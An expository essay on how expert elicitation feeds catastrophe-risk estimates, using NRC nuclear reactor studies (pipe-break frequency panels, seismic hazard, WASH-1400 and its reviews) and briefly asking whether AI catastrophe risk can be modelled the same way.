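# Expert Estimates of Catastrophe Risk: Model Parameters versus the Final Probability

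## Two ways to ask experts about a catastrophe

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgments as numbers with stated uncertainty. Regulators and engineers use it when they have too little data to settle a decision, which is normal for catastrophes because the events that matter most have happened rarely or never. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, has relied on elicited judgments in many of its decisions. NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) divides the procedure into ten steps, including choosing a panel, training its members to estimate probabilities, holding workshops in which they challenge one another, and combining their answers. The guidance recommends collecting data instead whenever possible.

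Direct elicitation means asking experts for the probability or frequency of the catastrophe itself. An analyst studying a particular reactor could ask a panel, "How often will this reactor suffer core damage?", meaning damage to the fuel at its centre. Parameter elicitation means asking experts for an input to a model, which then computes the probability of the catastrophe. The analyst could ask, in the words of NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), "How often do we expect a pipe of this size to break?" The pipe question is narrower, and its answer is of little use until somebody works out what a broken pipe leads to.

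NRC staff make a similar but not identical distinction. They separate judgments used directly in a decision from judgments used in an analysis whose output informs the decision. Their example of the first is a table in which experts rank technical issues by importance, and it contains no accident probabilities. Their examples of the second include earthquake hazard, human error and the frequency of pipe breaks.

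American regulators first asked experts for the probability directly. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated in 1957 that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, wanted a probability to go with that figure, so it polled experts. It reported a chance of about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) and conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude". According to Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would lend credence to the idea that anybody could.

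In 1953 the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford site, where the company ran reactors for the government, had already proposed the alternative, which was to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, judge each event separately and then combine the results. As Bartel tells it, the company realised within eight months that it could not get realistic probabilities this way. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and their failure data did not suit the method. No one on the project, engineer or statistician, knew enough about both statistics and how a reactor worked. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, did not publish such a calculation for whole reactors until 1975, in the study known as WASH-1400.

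### A small reactor

A toy case shows how the calculation works. Every number in it is invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.

Water carries heat away from a reactor's core through one large pipe. If the pipe breaks, two safeguards can each prevent damage to the core: electric pumps that inject emergency water, and a tank that drains into the core by gravity. The core is damaged only if the pipe breaks and both safeguards fail.

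The pipe break is the initiating event, which starts the accident sequence. Suppose it happens once in 1,000 years of operation, the pumps fail one time in 50, and the tank also fails one time in 20 when the pumps have failed. An event tree is a diagram that follows the initiating event forward, branching at each safeguard depending on whether it works. This tree has three paths. Over a million years of operation, with 1,000 pipe breaks, the number of times each path occurs is as follows.

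| After the pipe breaks | Outcome | Times in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps work | Safe | 980 |
| Pumps fail, tank works | Safe | 19 |
| Pumps fail, tank fails | Core damage | 1 |

The last row is the product of the three inputs:

1/1,000 per year × 1/50 × 1/20 = 1/1,000,000 per year.

Where did the one in 50 for the pumps come from? Here the analyst works backwards, with a fault tree, which traces a system failure to the combinations of smaller failures that cause it. Say there are two pumps on a shared power supply, and one pump is enough. The system then fails if the power fails *or* if both pumps fail. Give the power supply one failure in 100 and each pump one in 10. Both pumps fail together on 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100 of occasions, provided the failures are independent. The "and" in the tree means multiplying. The "or" means adding, near enough, so the system fails on about 1/100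 + 1/100 = 1/50 of occasions. (The exact figure is 0.0199, because plain addition counts twice the occasions when both things go wrong.)

Probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, combines event trees, fault trees and data to estimate accident frequencies for a whole plant. The analyst repeats the analysis for every initiating event on the list, including fires, floods and earthquakes, and adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end the same way. Resources' *A Note on the Rasmussen Report* gives a real example of a sequence like the toy one, in which a large pipe breaks, the emergency cooling and containment spray fail, and the containment gives way and releases radioactivity. The NRC sorts these studies into three levels. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material, and Level 3 adds health effects and economic losses. Uncertainty grows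 at each step.

The top event is the one outcome whose probability the whole model computes, which here is core damage. Asking experts a direct question means asking them about this event. The NRC's glossary entry *Top event* uses the term more narrowly, for any of the headings across the top of an event tree, such as "pumps work", each of which has its own fault tree.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) defines a frequency as an average number of occurrences per unit of time. When the frequency is very small, the paper calls the matching interval between events "a theoretical concept". It is used in practice to compute other things, such as the chance of an accident over a given period. A frequency of one in a million years therefore does not mean that a reactor will run for a million years and then fail.

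### What the final number rests on

The toy reactor's one-in-a-million figure depends on a structure and on parameters. The structure is the set of claims that a broken pipe threatens the core, that either safeguard is enough to save it, and that no other route to core damage matters. The parameters are the numbers attached to the pipe, the pumps, the power supply and the tank. Siu and colleagues describe PRA models in these terms, with event trees and fault trees as the structure and component failure rates as typical parameters.

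With more than one expert, the answer also depends on how their estimates are combined. Suppose three experts estimate the frequency of a pipe break at one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 years. The ordinary average is 0.0037 per year, while the geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 0.001. In the toy model, the frequency of core damage is then either 3.7 or 1 per million years. NRC cites work by the decision analyst Stephen Hora in which geometric combination did best when experts were independent and well calibrated, but its performance relative to equal-weight averaging declined as they became less so. A panel can also reach a consensus through discussion, but that consensus may capture only a narrow part of what the wider field believes.

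When an analyst asks experts directly for the probability of a catastrophe, the structure and parameters behind their answers stay unstated, and the analyst can only choose how to combine the answers. In parameter elicitation, the structure is written down, so other people can criticize it. Some of the parameters come from operating records, and the experts estimate the ones that records can't supply. The rule for combining the experts' opinions still matters, but the analyst applies it to opinions about components such as pipes rather than about the probability of the catastrophe.

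Asking experts about a model's parameters makes their disagreements easier to investigate. If one expert estimates that core damage happens once in 100,000 years and another says once in 10 million, nobody can tell whether they differ about the pipe, the tank, or some route that neither has mentioned. If they differ by the same factor about the pipe, the analyst at least knows which evidence to look for. But experts who answer only about pipes can't account for a fire that the diagram leaves out. Analysts call this a problem of completeness, meaning whether the model includes every important route to the top event. A direct estimate of the final probability can make some allowance for unlisted routes, although no one can check whether it does.

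### Checking the parts and checking the total

Validation means checking a model against observation, and a model can pass at one level while remaining unchecked at another.

Parameters are usually the easiest to check. If a hundred plants each test two pumps every month, they produce 2,400 trials a year, so analysts could detect a failure rate of one in 10 almost at once. Even the pipe break, at one in 1,000 reactor-years, would occur about once a decade across a hundred reactors.

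Links between the parts are harder. The toy model assumed that the two pumps fail independently. Bartel gives the standard counterexample, in which the same faulty maintenance ruins both pumps. Suppose that whenever one pump fails, the other fails half the time. Each pump still fails on one occasion in 10, so separate records for each pump look the same as before. But both now fail together on one occasion in 20 instead of one in 100, the system fails on about 6 in 100, and core damage becomes three times as frequent. To catch the error, someone has to look at joint failures. The tank raises a similar problem, because its one in 20 has to hold when the pipe has broken and the pumps have already failed, and an earthquake that broke the pipe may have cracked the tank as well. Other links are physical. Engineers need an experiment or a good simulation to find out whether the tank's water would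 keep the core cool.

The final output is the hardest to check. At one in a million per reactor-year, a hundred reactors would produce one damaged core every 10,000 years on average. Siu and colleagues accept that the accidents a PRA deals with are generally too rare for anyone to validate the model against accident statistics. They argue that pooling data from the world's reactors helps less than it seems to, because the resulting average treats all plants as interchangeable, while a plant's risk depends heavily on its own design and operation. Components are roughly interchangeable, so a pump in one plant is a fair guide to a pump in another. Evidence therefore accumulates for the components at the bottom of the tree. It supports the final probability only to the extent that the model links component failures to core damage correctly and includes every route to it, and any errors in the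 component estimates carry through to the final probability.

### A matter of degree

The difference between the two questions is a matter of degree. A pipe-break frequency already combines the contributions of corrosion, fatigue, bad welds and inspections that missed a crack. An analyst could draw a fault tree for the pipe and ask experts how fast cracks grow, and a crack specialist would then see the pipe question as the direct one. In practice, it makes sense to stop splitting at quantities that people have counted or can judge with some confidence. An expert asked the direct question may well sketch a rough fault tree before answering.

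Splitting an accident into stages does not always give experts an easier question than asking about the whole accident. In the late 1960s American reactor experts began to argue about one stage of one accident sequence, whether a reactor would fail to shut down when a routine disturbance required it. Wellock reports that General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Even the lowest of those experts' estimates is about 40 billion times General Electric's. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, had estimated that shutdown systems fail about once in a thousand demands. He included causes that disable all the redundant parts at once, such as an electrical fire or a shared manufacturing defect. A defect of that kind had already disabled the shutdown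 relays at a West German reactor.

Modeling part of the structure doesn't guarantee a useful estimate either. For an unpublished update of the 1957 study, analysts combined judgment and failure data with block diagrams of the plant's systems, and estimated an accident probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor-year. Wellock writes that the regulatory staff concluded such estimates were useless. Parameter elicitation needs a structure that people have reason to believe, with parameters that someone can estimate better than the final probability.

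Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, also call for scenarios that run from a hazard to a harm, with estimates for the steps. It is an open question whether there is a model of AI catastrophe whose parameters experts could supply, as they supply pipe-break frequencies. Without one, an expert has to give the final probability directly, and the structure behind it stays in the expert's head.

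## What nuclear expert panels were asked to estimate

NRC lists past cases where expert judgments were used directly in a decision separately from those where they were fed into an analysis. In the first list, panels ranked technical issues in the design of advanced control rooms, in cable fires, and in the cooling of a reactor core after a pipe break. The second list includes earthquake hazard, human error, pipe breaks, a 1990 study of severe accidents at five plants, and the Department of Energy's work on the chance of volcanic events at its planned waste repository.

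Neither list includes core damage. The volcano item comes closest to a direct question about a catastrophe, since an eruption through a waste repository would itself be a disaster, but the harm would still depend on how much waste the eruption released.

The pipe-break study deserves the closest look, because its published record runs from the questions to the final frequencies.

### Why the NRC needed a panel for pipe breaks

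A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a breach that lets water escape from a reactor's cooling system faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. American rules require a plant to cope with the worst case, in which the largest pipe snaps in two and water pours from both ends. In most pressurized-water reactors, which keep their cooling water liquid under high pressure, that pipe is about 30 inches across. Engineers regard such a break as extremely unlikely, and the NRC wanted to know whether a smaller one would be a more sensible basis for design. To decide, its staff needed to estimate how often breaks of each size would occur. NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*, published in 2008 and usually called NUREG-1829, describes how they made those estimates.

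Analysts could not estimate the frequency of loss-of-coolant accidents (LOCAs) from pipe breaks directly from operating records. Thin tubes inside steam generators had ruptured several times, but no pipe in the main cooling system had ever broken badly enough to count as a LOCA. Analysts had instead counted leaks and multiplied by the chance that a leaking pipe goes on to break. A 1999 study sponsored by the NRC calculated that chance as 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres, which gives one in 40 for a 100-millimetre pipe. For pipes wider than 250 millimetres, it used a fixed chance of one in 100.

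The rule came from work on fatigue cracks and may not apply to other kinds of damage. Some pipes fail without leaking first. At the Surry plant in 1986, flowing water thinned an 18-inch pipe until it ruptured.

Past rates can also be poor predictors of future ones. In the late 1970s a form of corrosion cracking spread through American boiling-water reactors, the other main design. For about four years engineers found such cracks roughly ten times as often as before, and then repairs and better water chemistry brought the rate below its old level.

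The other tool was fracture mechanics, which calculates from stresses and material properties how a crack starts, grows and breaks the pipe. Its results depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. In one comparison, analysts changed only the assumption about how the cracked metal fails, from tough base metal to more brittle weld metal, and the chance of failure for a given leak shifted by up to five orders of magnitude. NRC notes that either assumption could be realistic for a particular weld. The staff therefore turned to people who could weigh both kinds of evidence.

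### Twelve panelists and five base cases

The staff approached 25 of 55 candidates and chose 12. The panelists came from reactor vendors, consultancies, an American utility, national laboratories, and regulatory bodies in Sweden and Germany, and each had at least 25 years of relevant experience. Most knew about metal, cracks and inspection, but few specialized in how water flows out of a hole. They therefore judged breaks by the size of the opening, and the staff supplied formulas to convert that size into a flow rate in gallons per minute.

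The panel drew up much of the structure itself. It separated pipes from other parts such as the reactor vessel, pumps and valves, and divided the piping into named systems. For each system it listed the geometry, loads, materials, ways the metal could age, and maintenance that might catch the damage. It included "unanticipated" as an aging mechanism for every piping system in both reactor types. This let panelists account for damage nobody had yet seen, but each had to judge how much to allow for it.

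The panel defined five base cases for piping to give everyone a common starting point. Each specified a pipe, its metal, one or two aging mechanisms and an inspection regime. Four panelists then calculated how often the pipe in each case would break.

William Galyean started with the record of the whole American fleet, which had run for 2,647 reactor-years without a loss-of-coolant accident of the relevant kind. A standard statistical method counts zero events as half an event, which gave him a frequency of about 1.9 in 10,000 per reactor-year. He divided this among systems in proportion to their recorded cracks and leaks, then cut the frequency by about a factor of three for each step up in break size. Bengt Lydell started with individual welds and multiplied the rate at which inspectors found damage by an estimated chance of rupture. David Harris and Vic Chapman used fracture-mechanics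 programs.

The widest disagreement concerned an injection line in a pressurized-water reactor. For the smallest size of break, the four estimates were:

| Panelist | Method | Breaks per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Galyean | Operating records, from the fleet down | 2.3 |
| Lydell | Operating records, from the weld up | 16 |
| Harris | Fracture mechanics | 62 |
| Chapman | Fracture mechanics | 0.0000067 |

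Harris's figure is about nine million times Chapman's. The panel learned that the main reason was a different assumption about a metal sleeve that protects the nozzle from sudden temperature changes. Harris had assumed that the sleeve had failed and that a crack had already started, because that was the usual condition when cracks had appeared in service. Chapman had assumed that the sleeve was intact. When Harris ran a calculation with an intact sleeve, the gap shrank to a factor of about a thousand. Nobody fully explained the remaining difference.

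Galyean's and Lydell's estimates for the smallest break were within a factor of ten of each other in all five cases. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lydell's database included all of Galyean's data and both made similar assumptions about how rarely a small break becomes a large one. Panelists who used the base cases generally preferred these two sets of results to the fracture-mechanics ones.

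### Ratios instead of frequencies

Each panelist chose a base case and judged how many times more or less likely a break was in another part of the plant. No question required an absolute frequency. The staff reasoned that piping experts can compare two pipes more reliably than they can estimate how often either will break.

A training exercise gave this idea some support. The staff asked panelists and project team members about the health of older American men, and had them give ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 61% of the time for rates of illness and about 71% of the time for ratios between age groups. People were overconfident on both kinds of question, though the subject had little to do with reactor piping.

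Each panelist gave a median, a lower bound and an upper bound for every ratio. They judged the true value equally likely to be above or below the median, with a 5% chance of being below the lower bound and a 5% chance of being above the upper bound. Panelists also had to explain their reasons to a team of interviewers in a day-long private session.

In an example from the staff's instructions, a panelist compares the system that removes heat after shutdown with the hot leg, the large pipe that carries hot water out of the reactor vessel. He decides that the smallest category of break is 100 times as likely in the shutdown system as in the hot leg. His ratios for the next four sizes are 50, 20, 10 and 5. The ratio for the largest is zero, because no pipe in the shutdown system is big enough to have a break that size.

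Lydell's base-case frequency for the smallest hot-leg break was 0.74 per million years. If the panelist starts from that frequency, his ratio of 100 implies 74 breaks per million years in the shutdown system.

The uncertainty carries through as well. The analysts treated each answer as a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that people judge in multiples, since "five times higher" and "five times lower" are then equally far from the middle. The width of such a distribution is its error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. NRC analysts generally gave the base cases an error factor of 3. Suppose the panelist puts bounds of 20 and 500 around his ratio of 100, which is an error factor of 5. For the product of two independent lognormal quantities, the medians multiply and the squares of the logarithms of the error factors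 add:

ln(EF) = √[(ln 3)² + (ln 5)²] ≈ 1.95, so EF ≈ 7.

His median estimate for the shutdown system is therefore 74 per million years, with a range from about 11 to 520. The mean is about 150, twice the median, because the high values pull the average up. If a panelist's bounds were lopsided, the analysts joined the lower half of one lognormal distribution to the upper half of another.

They repeated this for each system and added up the results. Panelists only had to cover systems that they thought together made up at least 80% of the total. If a panelist thought he had covered 85%, the analysts divided his sum by 0.85. The process was the same for parts other than pipes.

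To add the ranges, the analysts also assumed that a panelist who underestimated one system had underestimated all of them to the same degree. This let them add the 95th percentiles directly. Treating the errors as independent would have raised the medians without changing the means.

No two panelists used exactly the same approach to the questionnaire. A few gave absolute frequencies instead of ratios, and the analysts converted them. One used plant studies to give an overall figure for the piping of pressurized-water reactors, which the analysts divided among the systems according to how many welds each had. His answer was close to a direct estimate of the LOCA frequency. Many of the others had not worked out what their ratios added up to until the staff showed them at a later meeting. They could then revise their answers, but most left them unchanged.

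### What the panel's answers came to

The table gives the group's results for an average pressurized-water reactor after about 25 years of operation. The NRC calculated them by widening the ranges of unusually confident panelists and then taking the geometric mean of the panelists' totals. The error factors follow from the other columns.

| Opening larger than | Median, per million years | Mean, per million years | 95th percentile, per million years | Error factor |
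|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 inch | 3,900 | 7,300 | 23,000 | 6 |
| 1 5/8 inches | 140 | 640 | 2,400 | 17 |
| 3 inches | 3.4 | 16 | 61 | 18 |
| 7 inches | 0.31 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 20 |
| 14 inches | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 48 |
| 31 inches | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.081 | 68 |

The mean estimates are that a small break happens about once in 140 years of a reactor's operation and the largest break about once in 34 million years. For boiling-water reactors, the mean estimates range from about once in 1,500 years for a small break to about once in 160 million years for the largest, which only a rupture of the reactor vessel could cause.

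The panelists became less certain and disagreed more as the breaks got bigger and further from anything on record. For the largest break in the table, the mean is 24 times the median. An analyst who uses the mean is relying mostly on the upper part of the panelists' ranges, where they had the least evidence.

Only the estimate for the smallest category can be compared with actual events, since there is no such record for a 14-inch break. Steam generator tubes had ruptured badly enough to count four times in 1,133 reactor-years, or about 3,500 times per million reactor-years, and the panel estimated 3,700. But the staff had given the panelists 3,500 as a base case. Their answer shows that they saw little reason to depart from the record, which is reasonable but doesn't test their judgment.

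### How the averaging rule changed the answer

The analysts varied the shape of the distributions, the correlation between errors, and the correction for overconfidence, but the rule for combining the panelists' estimates affected the results more than any of these. According to NRC, the group's means and 95th percentiles were "significantly higher" under an arithmetic average or a mixture distribution than under a geometric average. A mixture distribution treats each panelist's whole distribution as equally likely to be the right one.

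The panelists' estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so a single high estimate can dominate an arithmetic average. If eleven of twelve experts estimate one break in 10 million years and the twelfth estimates one in 10,000, the geometric mean is about 1.8 breaks in 10 million years. The arithmetic mean is about 84 in 10 million, or 47 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the twelfth expert's estimate.

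Whether the geometric or arithmetic mean is better depends on why the twelfth expert disagrees. If she knows about a type of corrosion that her colleagues have missed, most of that information is lost in the geometric mean. But if she is wrong, her mistake largely determines the arithmetic mean. NRC staff used the geometric mean for their summary because it was close to the panel's median and so resembled a consensus. They declined to recommend any one set of frequencies for every purpose, and they considered the results of all the methods when they chose a break size for the proposed rule.

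They calculated a total from each panelist's answers and then averaged the totals. They were therefore averaging twelve or fewer estimates of the overall frequency of LOCAs, even though the questions had been about individual systems. They preferred not to combine the panelists' answers to each question first and calculate a single total from those. That would in effect have created a thirteenth panelist, whose answers came from people with different approaches and might well contradict each other.

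### What the panel left out

The ground rules narrowed the question considerably. Panelists were to assume that plants comply with the applicable codes, that regulators will keep managing the effects of aging at least as well as they do now, and that plants will run in future much as they have in the past. They excluded:

- earthquakes, severe water hammer and other rare loads, since they explicitly considered only loads that occur more than about once in 100 years;
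- valves that stick open, failed pump seals and other faults in moving parts, which are common enough to count from records;
- damage that starts elsewhere in the plant, such as a load dropped from a crane;
- peculiarities of one or two plants;
- counterfeit materials, avoided inspections and other blatant violations;
- large changes in operation, such as substantial increases in power.

Some of these exclusions are incomplete. Past violations contributed to some of the cracks and leaks in the databases, so anyone who extrapolates from the data assumes that violations will continue at about the same rate. The panelists also discussed safety culture at length. Many thought it could change the frequency of breaks at a particular plant, but they expected regulators to deal with bad cases and did not adjust the average for it.

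Most of the exclusions are reasonable. Earthquake risk varies from site to site, and many panelists knew little about it, so the NRC commissioned separate work on breaks caused by earthquakes. But the table covers only an average plant that follows regulations and isn't hit by an earthquake, so anyone building a full risk model has to add the excluded causes.

### From the frequencies to a plant model

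A PRA uses these frequencies where the toy reactor used an invented pipe-break figure. When the panel met, many plants' models used the frequencies from the 1999 study. The panel's estimate for medium breaks in pressurized-water reactors was about 20 times higher, partly because a form of corrosion cracking had appeared since that study. Its estimate for large breaks was slightly lower. If a plant adopted the new medium-break figure and changed nothing else in its model, the calculated contribution of those breaks to core damage would rise about twentyfold.

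Two analysts who accept the 2008 study can still enter different numbers in their models, because the panel estimated 7,300 small breaks per million years with ruptured steam generator tubes included and 1,900 without them. Many plant models treat a tube rupture as a separate initiating event, and an analyst who also uses the larger figure in such a model counts the ruptures twice.

A model may also need a frequency for a size between the panel's categories, such as breaks larger than 10 inches. The panel gave 1.6 per million years for breaks above 7 inches and 0.20 for those above 14. Using the frequency for the next smaller size, which NRC describes as the most conservative choice, gives 1.6. Linear interpolation gives 1.0. A straight line between the points on the study's own graph, which has logarithmic axes, gives about 0.55, although the staff warn readers not to take those lines as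 a recommendation. The highest of these answers is about three times the lowest, and choosing between the mean and the median, or between the geometric and arithmetic averages, adds further differences.

### Severe accidents

NUREG-1150, the 1990 study of five plants, extended the use of expert judgment to later stages of an accident. According to NRC, experts judged failure frequencies and recovery actions, and also how an accident would progress once it was under way and how radioactive material would behave. Much of what an analyst needs to know at that stage is physical, such as how much pressure a containment building can bear or what molten fuel does when it reaches a concrete floor.

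Experts who answer such questions are partly judging the structure of the model. Everyone agrees that a pipe can break, so a panel only has to estimate how often. But experts may disagree about whether molten fuel could melt through a steel containment wall at all. If half of a panel thinks this is nearly certain and the other half thinks it is nearly impossible, the average is about one-half, which nobody on the panel believes. The average may still be a fair summary of the uncertainty, as long as the analyst doesn't take it to mean that the wall would fail in half of all such accidents.

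### Earthquakes

Seismic experts supply even more of the model's structure. In 1997 the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) set out a formal procedure for using their judgment, and American nuclear plants have used it widely since. Experts develop source models, which describe where earthquakes can start, how large they can be and how often they occur. They also develop ground-motion models, which describe how hard the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. Analysts combine the two into a hazard curve, which gives the yearly frequency of shaking above each level at the site.

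The hazard curve describes only ground shaking. Engineers supply a fragility curve for each important component, showing the probability that it fails at each level of shaking. Combining the two curves gives the frequency of earthquakes that disable the component, and that frequency goes into the plant's event trees and fault trees.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fault produces a large earthquake once in 500 years. Under one ground-motion model, one in 10 of these earthquakes shakes the plant hard enough to threaten its water tank, and under a rival model, one in 50 does. The experts give the models weights of 60% and 40%, so the combined chance is 0.6 × 1/10 + 0.4 × 1/50 = 0.068. Shaking this strong then occurs about once in 7,400 years. If the tank fails in a fifth of such cases, it fails from earthquakes about once in 37,000 years.

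The weights of 60% and 40% reflect how strongly the experts believe each account of the physics. They enter the calculation like any other parameter, but they concern which model structure is right. NRC therefore refers its staff to the SSHAC documents for problems in which experts have to build a model of a complex phenomenon or compare several models.

Under SSHAC, experts are also supposed to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views, including views that the people in the room don't hold. Panelists therefore spend much of their time reviewing other scientists' models and challenging one another in workshops. The pipe-break panelists also met to discuss the evidence, but they gave their estimates privately because the staff wanted to avoid group pressure.

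### Operators' mistakes

A human error probability is the chance that people fail at a defined task in a defined situation, for example, that a crew fails to start a backup pump within 20 minutes of an alarm. NRC staff have used elicitation to estimate such probabilities for several methods of human reliability analysis, the part of a PRA that deals with operators. The PRA model then uses these probabilities along with the failure rates of pumps and valves.

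Experts' answers depend heavily on how fully the question describes the situation. One expert may picture a single clear alarm and another a control room with dozens of alarms sounding at once, so they can give very different answers without disagreeing about how operators behave. For the 2024 guidance, staff asked colleagues what usually went wrong in elicitations, and a common problem was getting all the experts to understand the question in the same way.

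Other panels have judged events much rarer than an operator's mistake. In a 2015 project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, experts considered accidents in which high-pressure reactor water breaks through into low-pressure pipes. Some of the probabilities involved were below one in 100,000.

### Asking for something measurable

Some parameters mean nothing outside the model that uses them. In the 1990s the European Commission and the NRC ran joint expert studies of what happens after a reactor releases radioactive material, and they faced this problem with the spread of a plume downwind. A common model describes the plume's width at a distance x by the formula

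width = a × x^b,

where a and b are constants that depend on the weather. No one observes a or b. An expert who doesn't use this particular formula has no reason to hold an opinion about either.

The organisers instead asked about quantities measurable in principle, such as the concentration of a substance at a stated distance under stated weather conditions. Analysts then worked backwards to values of a and b that would reproduce the answers. Suppose an expert's answers imply a width of 80 metres at 1 kilometre and 500 metres at 10 kilometres. The width grows 6.25-fold over a tenfold increase in distance, so b = log(6.25)/log(10) ≈ 0.80 and, with x in metres, a ≈ 0.33. In practice experts give ranges, so analysts look for a joint distribution of a and b whose predictions match those ranges at every distance. The two constants are usually linked in that distribution, since a higher value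 of one can compensate for a lower value of the other.

This approach lets experts who believe in different models answer the same question, and a later experiment could sometimes show who was right. To score the experts, organisers can add seed questions about the same kind of quantity, with answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

Working backwards can also expose a fault in the model. If the expert adds that the plume would be 600 metres wide at 30 kilometres, no choice of a and b fits all three answers, because the formula with the values above gives about 1,200 metres. Either the expert is wrong or the plume doesn't follow the formula. The organisers would not have seen this conflict if they had asked only for a and b.

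## How far nuclear risk models have been checked against experience

A plant model combines an expert panel's pipe-break frequency with many other numbers, and the result depends on all of them and on the model's structure. It is therefore unclear what calling the whole model "validated" means. Engineers have checked the failure rates of pumps and valves thoroughly, whole safety systems fairly well, and the physics of a melting core in part. They can't check the frequency of core damage in the same way because reactors have had so few accidents.

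### WASH-1400 and its reviewers

In the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American design, and extended the results to 98 others. They estimated roughly one core-damage accident every 200 years across all 100 reactors, or one every 20,000 years for a single reactor, with an uncertainty of a factor of five.

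Many of the inputs came from outside the nuclear industry. NRC's *10 CFR 50.46 LOCA Frequency Development* explains that at the time of WASH-1400, commercial reactors had run for fewer than 200 reactor-years, too few to show how often their pipes break. The WASH-1400 team looked at naval and experimental reactors, British military information, commercial power plants, and oil and gas pipelines. The pipelines had the most complete records, so the team based its pipe-break frequencies on those, adjusted for the length of pipe. That adjustment doesn't account for pipelines carrying different fluids at much lower temperatures. When analysts revised the frequency of small breaks in 1999, they still had no such breaks to count, so they started from the WASH-1400 figure and updated it.

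In response to complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group in 1977, chaired by Harold Lewis of the University of California. Its members included earlier critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed fault trees and event trees as a method but criticized much of what Rasmussen's team had done with them.

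Lewis and colleagues' sharpest criticism of WASH-1400 concerned shared causes of failure. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail to insert. In one model, the rods failed independently, each with a probability of one in 10,000, so the chance of all three failing was one in a trillion. In the other, whenever one rod failed there was a 1% chance that they all did, which gives one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have been one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They preferred an estimate by NRC staff for the whole shutdown system, which started from one recorded failure in 659 reactor-years and was four to five times higher than the WASH-1400 figure.

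The reviewers did not object to expert judgment itself. They noted that Rasmussen's team had used it for individual steps in an accident sequence, and that nobody had supplied a subjective probability for core melt as a whole. They compared good judgments to racetrack odds, which match the results closely over the long run because the people setting them have watched many races. They worried about events nobody had experienced, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

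The reviewers could not say whether the overall figure was too high or too low. The team had not accounted for operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which made the estimate too high, and had treated shared causes of failure poorly, which may have made it too low. The reviewers were sure only that the stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melt was much rarer than experience had already established.

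In the nuclear industry's reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, Science Applications, Inc. argued that the WASH-1400 average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, but it also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

The Commission responded on 18 January 1979 in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the study's components where the data were adequate. Staff could rank accident sequences and compare designs, provided they took the criticisms into account.

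Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. A routine disturbance, a small leak and human error all played a part. WASH-1400 had ranked these among the important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had pointed out six months before the accident that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this.

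The accident supported that ranking but did little to test the estimated probability of core damage. The reviewers had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At the estimated rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of any core damage in that time was about 1.5%, and at the top of the study's error range it was about 7%. An accident at those odds is surprising but doesn't prove the estimate wrong. It fits the reviewers' view that the range should have been wider.

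### Parts, systems and physics

American plants now report equipment failures to an industry database, and the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory use the reports to calculate and publish average failure rates. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) describes how the NRC uses these rates in its own models of every operating American plant.

The NRC has compared such records with the component failure rates used in earlier risk studies, and Siu and colleagues report that the two generally agree. They don't find this surprising, because analysts had taken those rates from operating experience. Comparing whole systems is a harder test, because a system's predicted failure rate depends on the fault tree as well as on the component failure rates. The models and the records were reasonably consistent for four of the five types of system that the NRC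 compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth.

Siu and colleagues also note that some early studies used expert judgment to estimate the frequencies of initiating events, and that these estimates turned out to be higher than later statistics showed. The experts had erred on the side of caution, at least for events common enough to be counted afterwards.

Some checks have not supported the models. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the industry's safety record, argued in a 2000 report that risk studies assumed far fewer mistakes by plant workers than operating experience showed. The report also described a backup shutdown system that proved less reliable than modeled. NRC staff preparing the pipe-break elicitation noted that analysts had seldom compared fracture-mechanics calculations with actual failures. They thought a calculation meant to cover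 60 years should first reproduce the failures seen in the first 20 or 30.

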